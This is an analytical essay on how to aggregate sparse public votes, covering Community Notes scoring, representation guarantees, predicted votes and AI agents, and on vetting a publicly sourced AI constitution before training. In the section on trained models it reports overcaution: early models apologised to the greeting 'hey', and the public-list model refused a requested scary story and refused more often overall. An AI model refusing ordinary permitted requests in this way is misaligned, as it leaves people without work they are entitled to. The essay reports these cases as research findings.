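He tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It accepted 75% of the notes X had published, typically 0.9 hours sooner than X did. It also accepted 35,945 notes that X hadn't published, which would have raised the number of published notes by 39%.

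Laprevotte judged the quality of these additions using ratings that X collects by showing notes to users at random. This reduces the problem of people choosing what to rate, as randomly assigning songs did in the online-radio study. Of the ratings for the added notes, 85.8% were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for all notes X published. Lowering X's threshold to add a similar number of notes instead gave 83.8%.

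Of the notes the rule accepted early, 34% no longer met its conditions by the time X would have locked their status. If the rule waited until then to decide, it would add only 22,351 notes, but 91.0% of the random ratings would be favourable, about the same as for the notes X itself accepted. The fourth condition also mattered. Without it, the rule added 139,019 notes, and 82.7% of the ratings were favourable.

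X made a similar change in late 2025, adding a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte loosened a reconstruction of that model until it added as many notes as his own rule. The notes that only the reconstruction accepted did about 2 points better than those that only his rule accepted.

### Giving some raters more weight

Another way to decide sooner is to get more information from each rating. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater to X's model:

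rating = overall mean + rater tendency + (rater sensitivity × note quality) + (rater position × note position)

Sensitivity measures how closely a person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes, after the model accounts for the person's generosity and politics. Each person's sensitivity starts at 1, which gives them the same influence as in X's model, and drifts towards zero if they rate at random. In 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the lowest 1% of raters had less than half the normal influence, and the highest 1% had at least 1.45 times the normal influence.

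The researchers tested how quickly each model's scores stabilized, using notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings. They estimated each note's quality from its first few ratings, or from a random selection of all its ratings, and compared that estimate with the same model's later one. An error of 0 means the early and later scores match perfectly, and an error of 2 means they are unrelated.

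| Ratings used | X's model, random selection | X's model, first to arrive | Weighted model, first to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

When ratings were selected at random, the weighted model needed 26% to 40% fewer of them than X's model to reach the same accuracy. The table also shows that early ratings do not represent later ones well, since the first 80 ratings were only slightly more informative than 40 chosen at random.

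Goyal and colleagues point out that a model could do well on this test by settling quickly on the wrong answer, so they also simulated ratings with known note quality. When 30% of raters ignored quality, weighting reduced the error from 0.194 to 0.143. When all raters responded to quality, the error fell only from 0.107 to 0.101, so most of the benefit came from discounting uninformative raters.

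### Publishing too early or too late

Every rule for sparse ratings trades off two errors. It can publish something that looks like consensus only by chance, or withhold something that people on both sides really support. Measuring both errors requires knowing what people really support. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this possible by simulating notes and honest raters, then running X's code on the ratings.

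In a simulation where every rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication, and 7% of the notes it published did not deserve it. With ratings as sparse and uneven as on X, both figures rose to roughly 30–40%, even under favourable conditions. Other settings also differed, so missing ratings may not explain the whole increase. Both error rates rose when raters preferred notes from their own side and fell when they preferred notes from the other side.

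The penalty on quality therefore adds little certainty. But the mistaken publications did limited damage in the favourable case, where published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication. Many of the mistakes must therefore have been close to the publication threshold or failed only the test of political balance.

How much evidence to demand depends on the harm from each error. If F is the harm from publishing something without real support, and W is the harm from withholding something that has it, publication is worthwhile when:

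chance that the support is real > F ÷ (F + W)

If wrongly publishing a note does as much harm as wrongly withholding it, a chance above 50% that publishing is right is enough. If wrongly publishing does four times as much harm, the chance has to be above 80%.

On X, most people see a post soon after it appears, so many will miss a note that is published late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note is published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes reaching "helpful" status has broadly fallen since May 2024, and suggests that note writers may leave if most of their notes never appear. X can also correct a mistaken publication within hours, although some readers will already have seen the note. These conditions favour publishing notes fairly early and continuing to check them.

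### Applying this to AI rules

Mistakes are harder to correct in a list of AI rules than on X. Removing a rule after training means changing the model, testing it again and releasing a new version, while waiting another week for votes before training does little harm. This favours demanding more evidence than X does. But wrongly leaving out a rule is also harder to correct, because a statement that misses the list when voting closes may never be reconsidered. Organisers can reduce both errors by collecting more votes on promising statements before training, which X fails to do for most of its "needs more ratings" notes.

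X's penalty would need adjusting before organisers could use it on a Polis-sized project, because it mainly holds back items with fewer ratings than usual, and on a voting platform those are often the statements submitted late. Laprevotte's formula sets the number of imaginary ratings at 0.15 times the average number of real ratings per note. With 139 votes per statement, as in Collective Constitutional AI, that would be about 21. A late statement with 20 votes would then need close to unanimous support, an average of 0.82, to reach 0.40.

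The finding about early ratings probably applies to any platform where votes arrive in waves, but the size of the effect may differ. Raters on X find notes through the posts they read, whereas Polis selects the statements it shows, so its participants have less opportunity to vote only on subjects they care about. Publishing a draft constitution might still attract critics who had ignored the original vote, as publishing a note does on X.

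Organisers could also borrow a method from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which compares notes on the same post using only people who rated all of them. Differences between the notes' ratings then can't come from different people rating each one. These raters were similar to the full set of raters in generosity and political leaning. In a vote matrix as sparse as Collective Constitutional AI's, few people vote on both statements in any given pair, so organisers would have to deliberately show the borderline statements to the same participants. The comparison would still leave out people who skip some of those statements.

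Weighting raters is harder to justify for AI rules than for Community Notes. Notes make factual claims, which experts can check, so it can make sense to give more weight to people whose ratings have been informative. Goyal and colleagues defend unequal weights by arguing that they are combining information, not counting votes. But experts can't check whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. If someone rejects popular rules for reasons that don't fit the main political divide, the model would treat their dissent as noise and reduce their influence. That would undermine Huang and colleagues' argument for their process, which depends on every participant having an equal say.

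## How many votes are needed, and whether predicted votes can replace them

In Collective Constitutional AI, the smaller opinion group cast about 49 votes on a typical statement. If 85% of those were "agree" votes, the margin of error was about plus or minus 10 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it to 5 points takes four times as many votes, or about 196. The organisers could have got that many by recruiting about 4,000 people instead of 1,002, or by persuading the same people to vote on about 153 of the 275 statements instead of 38.

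That calculation covers one statement and one fixed group, and it assumes that opinions don't affect who votes. Some researchers have tried to prove guarantees for a whole list of statements. Others have tried to avoid collecting the extra votes by predicting them.

### Justified representation

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of statements as an election to fill a fixed number of places, k, on a list. Its basic standard of fairness is justified representation. If n people vote, any group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement must include at least one person who agrees with something on the list.

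Suppose 100 people vote and the list has five places, so a group of 20 is large enough. Sixty people agree with statements A1 to A5, and the other 40 agree only with B1 and B2. A list of the five most popular statements, A1 to A5, fails the standard because the 40 all agree with B1 but with nothing on the list. Replacing A5 with B1 would make the list meet the standard.

This standard is weak because one satisfied member is enough. Extended justified representation requires more for larger groups. In the example, if 40 people all agree with the same two statements, at least one of them must agree with two statements on the list.

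Justified representation differs from bridging, which would reject B1 because 60 people don't support it. A representative list could include both "common good before individual rights" and "individual liberty before collective welfare", which would give an AI model trained on it contradictory instructions. The theory still matters for bridging because both approaches depend on knowing which opinions the same people tend to hold.

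### Questions fixed in advance

Suppose the organisers decide before voting starts which statements each participant will see. Halpern and colleagues show that such a scheme can miss a large group even with a huge number of participants. Their simplest case has m statements, a list with two places, and participants who each vote on two statements:

1. An adversary picks three statements at random, which we can call 1, 2 and 3.
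2. Half the population agrees only with statement 1.
3. The other half agrees only with statements 2 and 3.

Half the population supports only statement 1, and the other half supports both statements 2 and 3. A fair list therefore has to include statement 1, but the organisers can't tell this from approval rates, because all three statements have 50% support. They can tell the statements apart only if someone votes on two of the three, since those votes can show that supporters of statement 2 also support statement 3 but not statement 1.

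Without such a vote, the organisers can only guess which two to list. Two of the three possible pairs include statement 1, so a guess succeeds two-thirds of the time.

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of statements. If the scheme covers one-eighteenth of them, the chance that it covers any of the three useful pairs is at most 3/18, or 1/6. Its chance of success is therefore at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. With 275 statements there are 37,675 pairs, so even about 2,093 questions would leave at least a one-in-six chance of failure. Doubling the number of statements roughly quadruples this number of questions. The argument holds even if each question reveals how the entire population would vote on the pair.

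Real participants vote on more than two statements. If votes were missing at random in the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in an average pair, and fewer than three would have voted on all the statements in an average set of three. The count for sets of three matters because useful information can also lie in combinations larger than pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe a case with seven statements that look identical unless people vote on three of them together.

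A computer search for harder cases raised the minimum to the order of m¹¹ questions for some list lengths, where m is the number of statements. For 275 statements, m¹¹ is about 7 × 10²⁶. No fixed scheme of practical size can therefore guarantee a representative list for every population. The figure is not an estimate of how many participants are needed, because the result leaves out a constant and concerns worst-case opinions.

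### Adaptive questioning

An adaptive scheme uses earlier votes to choose later questions. Polis's routing does this too, but it gives each statement its own priority and doesn't look for combinations that would serve a neglected group. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm does:

1. Start with any list of k statements.
2. Show new participants the whole list and some other statements.
3. Estimate how much each of the other statements would improve the list. A participant contributes 1 point for the first listed statement they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, so a statement adds most if it appeals to people whom the list has neglected.
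4. Add the best one and drop the statement whose loss costs least.
5. Repeat until no addition would raise the average score by 1/k or more.

The final list then satisfies extended justified representation. The number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but it is very large to begin with. For a list of five chosen from 275 statements, with 38 votes per person and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives about 3 billion participants. If the guarantee covers only groups at least twice as large, this falls to about 9 million.

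Step 2 also limits the length of the list, because each participant has to vote on every rule in it and at least one other statement. A list of 75 rules would require at least 76 votes from each participant, twice the average in the 2023 project.

The algorithm needed far fewer people in tests on 13 Polis datasets, which each had 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 statements. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements, and the algorithm selected five, seven or ten. The basic version often fell short. An improved version, which reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often, passed a check for extended justified representation in 83% of runs. In the other runs, the guarantee still held for groups a third larger than the standard requires. Picking the most popular statements failed the same check in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

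But most of the votes in those datasets were missing, so the researchers first filled them in with matrix factorisation, a form of matrix completion. The simulated participants' answers were therefore partly estimates. If real opinions are less orderly than the estimates, the test was too easy. If opponents of a statement had tended not to vote, the factorisation probably filled in some of their missing votes as support.

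Halpern and colleagues also removed statements with more than 60% approval because statements that nearly everyone approves make the standard trivial to meet, but these are the statements that organisers of a consensus list most want to find. The guarantees also don't cover statements submitted too late for enough people to vote on them, so the researchers suggest a submission deadline.

### A sample size for bridging scores

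Blair and colleagues, who proposed bridging scores that need no clustering, also worked out how many participants are enough to estimate one of them, pairwise disagreement:

participants = 9000 × ln(m ÷ δ) ÷ (ε² × γ³)

- **m** is the number of statements.
- **δ** is the acceptable chance that the estimate misses by ε or more.
- **ε** is the acceptable error in the score, which runs from 0 to 1.
- **γ** is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest chance that a participant votes on any given statement, and the smallest share of people on either side of any statement.

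With 275 statements, a 5% chance of failure, an error of 0.1 and a γ of 0.14, the formula gives about 2.8 billion people as a sufficient number, though far fewer may be enough in practice. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers may be infeasible and offer the formula as a guide to how the need for data grows.

| Change | Effect on the number of participants |
|---|---|
| Twice as many statements | 8% more |
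| Half the acceptable error | 4 times as many |
| Half the value of γ | 8 times as many |

Adding statements requires few additional participants if people vote on the same share of them. But people usually don't cast many more votes when a list gets longer, so the share they vote on falls and the number of participants needed rises steeply.

The formula also works badly for popular rules. If 96% of people agree with even one statement, γ can be at most 0.04, and the requirement rises to about 121 billion. Yet near-unanimous statements are the easiest to recognise as common ground. The requirement is this large because of the method of proof, and it is a poor measure of how hard the real task is.

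### Consensus as a range of opinions

In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) look for a range of acceptable positions instead of separate statements. They place opinions on a single scale, such as one from unrestricted AI development to a permanent ban on the most powerful systems. Each person accepts one continuous range on the scale. The algorithm finds the range with the greatest net agreement (supporters minus opponents), giving more weight to positions that many statements address. A platitude on a subject that nobody discusses therefore adds little.

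The theorem gives the number of statements to sample. For 100 voters, a permitted error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, that number is more than 100 billion. In simulations, about 138,000 statements or fewer were usually enough. But both the theorem and those simulations use every voter's opinion on every sampled statement, so no votes are missing.

The researchers then tried two ways of asking fewer questions. Asking a random subset of voters about each statement quickly made the results worse, even though the missing votes were unrelated to opinion. Choosing each voter's next question based on their earlier answers worked much better. If someone accepts one position and rejects another, the next question is about a position halfway between them, and this repeats until the boundary between what they accept and reject is clear. With 100,000 statements, each voter needed to answer only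 slightly more than 30 questions.

This saving depends on opinions fitting on a single scale, where someone who accepts two positions must also accept everything between them. One answer can then determine thousands of others. Opinions on AI rules may not fit on one scale, because they concern honesty, privacy, liberty and other matters. Even in vTaiwan's conversation about Uber, a much narrower topic, most of the variation in votes lay outside the main axis.

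### Voting with biased gaps

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) allow for votes that are missing in a pattern rather than at random. They study numerical scores, as in peer review, where a harsh reviewer's 6 may mean the same as a generous reviewer's 8. If each reviewer scores only a few papers, a paper's average can depend on who reviewed it.

The Mehestan algorithm compares pairs of people on items both have scored and uses the differences to put everyone's scores on a common scale. It then combines the scores while limiting how far any one person can move a result. A tighter limit protects better against malicious voters but requires more scores per item.

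One simulation had 150 voters and 300 items. Half the voters scored none of the best 20% of items, and the other half scored none of the worst 20%. Once voters had scored enough of the remaining items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well, while a simpler method that rescaled each voter's scores separately did not. When voters had scored the fewest items, the simpler method did better because too few voters had scored the same items.

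All the honest voters in this simulation had the same underlying preferences, as the main theorem also assumes. Missing scores could hide how good an item was, but there was no disagreement among these voters to hide. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with their limit on individual influence can guarantee recovery of the preferences of a mere majority. Mehestan also mainly solves the problem of voters scoring on different scales, which agree and disagree votes don't have.

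The four sets of guarantees make different assumptions about missing votes:

| Work | Assumption | Must voting be independent of opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues | Participants are a random sample and answer everything they see | Yes |
| Blair and colleagues | The chance of a vote depends on the statement, not the person | Yes |
| Blair, Armstrong and colleagues | Every voter's opinion on each sampled statement is known | No votes are missing |
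| Allouah and colleagues | Everyone has the same preferences, and voters' scores overlap enough | No |

None of these guarantees covers a divided public in which opponents of a statement tend to leave without voting.

### Predicted votes on Remesh

On the deliberation platform Remesh, participants answer an open question in their own words and then vote on a small share of each other's answers. Software predicts their remaining votes using a language model and a latent factor model, which describes people and answers by a few hidden traits, according to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Unlike the values Polis fills in by mean imputation, these predictions count towards the published agreement rates. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that the United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, in countries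 including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti.

In *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier prediction model on about 110 crowdworkers, who answered questions on topics such as their free time and politics. The researchers hid some of the votes and had the model predict them. Accuracy levelled off at about 70–80% once the model had around 15 answers per person, half of them agreement votes and half choices between two responses.

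They also estimated the standard error of the model's figure for the share of participants who agreed with each response, and got 1.5 points. At 15 answers per person, a typical response had only about six agreement votes. Without a model, reaching that precision on an evenly split response would take votes from about 100 of the 110 participants. The extra precision comes mostly from the model's assumptions about how opinions are related. A second, slower method gave almost the same standard errors, but it used the same assumptions.

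*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, by Konya, Qiu and colleagues, introduces a newer model and reports that its data efficiency keeps growing with scale. Data efficiency is the number of opinions estimated divided by the number of answers collected. Filling every blank in Collective Constitutional AI would give a data efficiency of 7.2 (275,550 cells ÷ 38,252 votes). But this ratio rises with every cell the model fills, even if the estimate is wrong, so it has to be reported with a separate measure of accuracy.

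### Accuracy for minority views

Even with an overall accuracy of 70–80%, predictions could be much less accurate for a minority. If a model is right 80% of the time for nine-tenths of participants and 30% for the rest, its overall accuracy is 75%. Bilich and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for people with minority views.

High accuracy can also be easy to achieve. On the median statement in Collective Constitutional AI, about 87.5% of voters were on the same side, assuming nobody passed. A program that always predicted the majority's vote would be right that often on such a statement but wrong about every dissenter.

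Such errors matter a great deal for bridging. In the invented population described earlier, group C makes up 10% of the public, and only 20% of its members agree with statement X. Suppose a model predicts everyone's vote on X correctly, except that it predicts agreement for half of the C members who disagree with it. The model is right about 96% of people, but C's predicted agreement is 60% instead of 20%. This raises X's group-aware consensus score from 0.14 to 0.43, which puts it above statement Y, at 0.34.

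Evidence from related tasks suggests that predicted votes could be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested how well three language models could predict 340 people's survey answers. All three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. On a question about vaccine safety, party was the only characteristic associated with larger errors in all three models after the researchers accounted for the others.

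The study also found that a prompt can improve predictions for individuals while making the overall distribution of answers less realistic. This can happen if a model predicts the most likely answer for everyone. If 70% of a group of similar people agree, predicting "agree" for all of them is correct 70% of the time, but the predicted agreement is 100%.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a similar pattern in summaries. The researchers asked 1,000 people for their opinions and whether they thought most Americans would disagree. Every language model tested wrote summaries that represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. Summarising opinions is a different task from predicting votes, but an organiser who used a language model for both could lose minority views at each step.

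### Agents that speak for participants

AI agents could go further and take part in a discussion on someone's behalf. In the November 2026 budget study by Anthis and colleagues, participants tried three methods. They gave 7.6 out of 10 to joining a discussion themselves, 6.9 to having an agent interview and represent them, and 6.1 to being interviewed by a single AI system that then wrote the policy.

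Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But the study measured satisfaction and perceived fairness, and didn't report how often an agent's vote would have matched its owner's, either overall or for people with minority views. People can be satisfied with an agent that gets several of their votes wrong, especially if they don't see those votes.

Participants also changed their preferred budgets, by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had represented them and 15.4 points after they had taken part directly. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency between two answers to the same question, but an agent that relies on an earlier interview can't detect when the person it represents has changed their mind.

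The agents didn't have equal influence either. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the final budget closer to their own side's preferences. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. In a vote, everyone's ballot counts the same however forcefully they argue. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

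### People who never answered

Predicted votes can't correct for missing votes when people's opinions affect whether they vote, unless the model has some evidence about the people who didn't vote. In the earlier example, 120 people agreed with a statement, 60 voted otherwise and 820 left it blank, although true agreement was 40%. With no other evidence, a model would predict that about 547 of the 820 agree. The completed table would show 667 supporters out of 1,000, the same mistaken 67% as the real votes alone. An analyst who mistook the predictions for real votes would also report a margin of error of 3 points instead of 7.

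A person's votes on other statements can help correct this error if the missing votes are missing at random (MAR). People who never joined have no other votes, so their votes have to be predicted from traits such as age and region. This assumes that they think like participants with the same traits. Demographic weighting relies on the same assumption, so predicting their votes adds no independent check on it.

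This limit matters more for more ambitious proposals. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes a matrix of preferences with a row for every person in the world. Nobody could collect more than a tiny fraction of its cells, so nearly all of them would be predictions.

Language models learn from text by many people who would never join a consultation, so their predictions could be better than a demographic average. But organisers can't tell how much better without asking some of the people who stayed away. Hiding votes from a model and having it predict them, as Bilich and colleagues did, tests it only on people who chose to take part.

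Predictions are safer for choosing which votes to collect next than for replacing missing votes. A platform could predict all the missing votes, find the statements whose place on the list depends most on those predictions, and ask participants to vote on those statements. If it stored the predictions separately and scored statements only on votes people had cast, a wrong prediction would waste a question but wouldn't count as someone's opinion.

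## Checking a shortlist before it becomes a set of rules

After scoring the 275 statements in Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers still had to decide how many to keep, which to combine and how to phrase them as training instructions. Participants didn't vote on any of these decisions.

### From statements to principles

The organisers kept the top-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and turned them into 75 principles. Two people independently split the statements into ideas, and three merged the duplicates, resolving disagreements by consensus.

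Huang and colleagues concede that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off. They mention that they could have matched the number of principles in Anthropic's list, 58, which would have cut the public list by 17 principles, or 23%. By comparison, a fresh set of votes would replace about 16% of the statements in the top half if the statements' true scores followed the bell curve assumed earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each score had a standard error of 0.055. The choice of target could therefore change the list at least as much as sampling error.

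Counting ideas also takes judgement, since "The AI should be kind, honest, and helpful" could be one idea or three. If the coders split the public's statements 10% more finely than the company's, they would need about 9% fewer public statements to reach 95 ideas.

Merging duplicates affects how much each idea counts in training. Constitutional AI picks a principle at random for each comparison between two responses, so an idea that appears in five principles guides about five times as many comparisons as one that appears in a single principle. Even after merging, five of the 75 public principles mention honesty or truth, and one mentions privacy. In their blog post, Huang and colleagues say keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that they aren't sure they made the right trade-off.

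Nobody voted on the merged wording, which can have less support than the statements it combines. Suppose three statements each have 90% support in both opinion groups, giving each a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of 0.81. If different people object to each one, only 70% of each group accepts all three, and the combined principle would score 0.49, well below the cut-off of 0.723. Readers also can't trace the principle about accepting different kinds of people back to its votes, because the published table lists two statements about asking for clarification as its originals.

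Rewording can turn a modest request into an extreme one. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be respectful", but the training instructions were to choose the response that is "most respectful" or, in another principle, "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public list refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. People who don't want a frightening chatbot may still want it to write horror stories on request.

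Whether a principle is worded positively or negatively also matters. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model use 185 principles to choose between responses. The odds that its choice matched a human's were 27% higher when the principle was worded positively. But the models they later trained followed negatively worded principles better, so neither wording is clearly safer.

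### The trained model's results

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public list and one on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a released model of the same size, as a check on their training.

| Test | Public list | Anthropic's list | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
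| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons per pair of models. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls the harmlessness gap "only just" statistically significant, while the earlier blog post reports no significant difference. The paper's table labels the harmlessness row "harmfulness", apparently by mistake, since the text treats a higher score as better.

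The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark measures whether a model's answers follow stereotypes when the context doesn't settle the question. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. The blog post describes the overall difference as clear but small. On a test that compares models' answers with US opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group. The researchers attribute this to more frequent refusals.

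These tests compare two whole lists. No experiment in the project compares versions of the public list that differ only in their borderline principles, so the results don't show whether swapping those principles would change the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

Training decisions may have hidden some effects. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, which they later called "likely a mistake" because some public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" by apologizing for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and found that the weighting mattered much more than expected.

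### How much a single principle matters

Other experiments suggest that many principles are redundant. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained one small Llama model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 of them, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The second model resisted attempts to get around its safety training better (0.68 against 0.58, where higher is better) and refused misuse about as well (0.69 against 0.70). *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) used principles to predict people's choices between responses and found little improvement beyond 20 to 30 principles. On one dataset, adding more made the predictions worse because weaker principles together outweighed better ones.

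Putting a rule on the list also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a separate copy of Llama compare each trained model with the original on each of the 58 principles and pick the one that fitted the principle better. On average, it picked the trained model only about 46% of the time.

But a rule can change how a model handles one kind of request without affecting its scores on general benchmarks. In an experiment Caputo describes, a model trained on a single broad principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, behaved quite well, but specific principles gave better control over the behaviours they targeted. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for acting in the patient's interest were already high and barely changed, while scores for autonomy and justice changed more. A borderline rule is therefore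 most likely to matter if it requires something the model doesn't already do.

Standard benchmarks can miss such changes. *Beyond Preferences* compares two models, each trained on a different ten-principle constitution. One constitution dealt almost entirely with style and clarity. The models' knowledge and bias scores were nearly identical. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained on the style-focused list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its responses, compared with 11% for the other model.

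To test borderline rules directly, researchers could train several models on each version of the list, using different random seeds, and give them prompts written for the rules that differ between versions. With only one model per version, chance differences in training could look like effects of a rule.

### A second vote on the shortlist

Organisers can reduce the uncertainty about which rules the public supports by splitting the vote into two stages:

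1. Run a sparse, open vote in which participants propose statements, and use it to find candidates.
2. Shortlist the statements above the cut-off and those just below it, so that the second vote can rescue statements as well as remove them.
3. Merge and reword the shortlisted statements, then put the final wording on the ballot.
4. Invite a fresh random sample of the public to vote on every item.
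5. Decide which rules to adopt from the second vote alone.

The last step removes the winner's curse from the first stage, because the votes that put a statement on the shortlist no longer count. Some of the bias would return if the organisers then picked only the top scorers from the new ballot, so accepting every statement that reaches a fixed level of support is better than accepting a fixed number of statements.

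*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a similar final check. After drafting a policy, organisers recruit a new group whose demographics match the public's, explain the issue to them, and ask them to vote on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

For a ballot of 95 ideas, 400 people would cast 38,000 votes, about as many as the 38,252 in the original exercise. The number of people needed in each opinion group is:

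people = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For 85% agreement and a margin of 5 points, this again gives about 196 people (3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025). A sample of 400 provides that many in each group if it splits into two equal groups. With a 65/35 split, the smaller group would have 140 people and a margin of 5.9 points. Getting 196 people in that group would take a sample of 560 and 53,200 votes. If the smaller group were 10% of the public, the sample would need 1,960 people and 186,200 votes, unless the organisers could identify the group's members in advance and invite more of them.

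With two groups of 200 people and 85% agreement in each, chance alone would leave the GAC score between about 0.66 and 0.78. The range for an average statement in the original vote is 0.62 to 0.83, so this is only a moderate improvement. The larger benefit is that the same people vote on every item, so late statements get as many votes as early ones and participants don't choose which rules to judge.

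### Fatigue and non-response

In Polis conversations short enough to finish, Gelauff measured a pace of about seven seconds per vote. At that pace, 95 votes would take 11 minutes, though long principles would take more time to read. Many people might stop early. Across all the conversations, three-quarters of participants cast no more than 63 votes in their first session, though they were free to leave at any point.

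Organisers could pay participants for finishing, and could show the items in random order so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same rules. They could also ask 800 people to each vote on a random half of the ballot. Every item would still get about 400 votes, and the votes left out by design would be missing completely at random (MCAR). Organisers should offer "unsure" as an answer and record which items each person saw, so that analysts can distinguish uncertainty from quitting.

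Refusals are a bigger problem because everyone who takes part can complete the ballot even when most of the people invited don't take part. Suppose 40% of those invited respond, and 85% of the respondents agree with a rule. If support is 20 points lower among the people who refuse, true support is 73%, and the 12-point error is more than twice the planned margin. Sortition doesn't solve this, because it draws on volunteers. To estimate the gap, organisers could contact a random subset of the people who refused and offer them more money and a shorter ballot.

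### Defining the groups on the second ballot

When every participant votes on every statement, analysts don't have to fill in missing votes before forming opinion groups. But a shortlist of popular statements contains little information about how people disagree. If nearly everyone accepts every statement, the groups could reflect small quirks in the votes rather than a real divide.

The organisers could repeat about ten divisive statements from the first vote in the second, including the pair about the common good and individual liberty. They would use these statements only to sort people into groups, with a method chosen before the second vote. This keeps the votes that define the groups separate from the votes that decide the rules. With 400 people, it adds about 4,000 votes.

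Organisers could also report the lowest support in any demographic group, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* does. These groups are easy to explain, but they may not match the disagreements about AI. The lowest of several noisy estimates also understates the true lowest support on average. If ten separate groups of 40 people all had 85% true support, the lowest observed figure would typically be about 76%. Organisers would need larger groups or a correction for this bias.

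### Judging rules one at a time and together

*Beyond Preferences* shows why a second ballot should include the whole list. In its survey, 51 people compared two complete lists of ten principles. For governing AI in the United States, 40 preferred the same list, ten preferred the other and one had no preference. Another 50 people rated the principles individually, and their support for the two lists didn't differ significantly. On a five-point scale, their average ratings for governing AI were 4.39 for the list that the 40 people preferred and 4.44 for the other.

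People may therefore approve of every rule on a list and still find the list inadequate. Many who preferred the winning list mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which the other list hardly covered. The samples were small and came from an online panel, so the results are better evidence for asking both kinds of question than for the exact level of support. The researchers say their method produces only candidate constitutions, which the people affected should discuss and ratify.

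Participants can also rank the rules by importance, as Swiss residents did with the articles of the *Apertus* charter. Every article had high approval, but the one on knowledge and reasoning ranked far above the rest. Huang and colleagues gave all principles equal status and left the model to handle conflicts between them. A ranking would give developers some guidance on those conflicts, though votes on actual cases would give more.

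OpenAI's 2025 exercise used specific cases, each a prompt with four responses, three of which reflected different realistic opinions. Putting a few such cases beside each rule on a constitution ballot could show whether people who agree on "respect privacy" also agree on what the model should do in each case.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

In the *Apertus* survey, the level of agreement depends on whether people who answered "neutral" or "unsure" are counted. The developers leave them out and report average agreement of 97.3%. Including them in the total, as Polis's scores do with passes, lowers the average to 90.8% and agreement with the article on sustainability from 93.6% to 86.0%. Both methods are defensible, but an organiser who chooses between them after seeing the results can decide whether a rule passes.

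Publishing an analysis plan before the second vote prevents this. The plan would set out the ballot wording, how organisers will treat "unsure" answers and unfinished ballots, how they will define the groups, and how much support a rule needs. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) did something similar in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, for a German survey about public discussions run by AI. They registered their design, hypotheses and analysis plan before the survey began, and excluded the 100 people who took part in a trial run.

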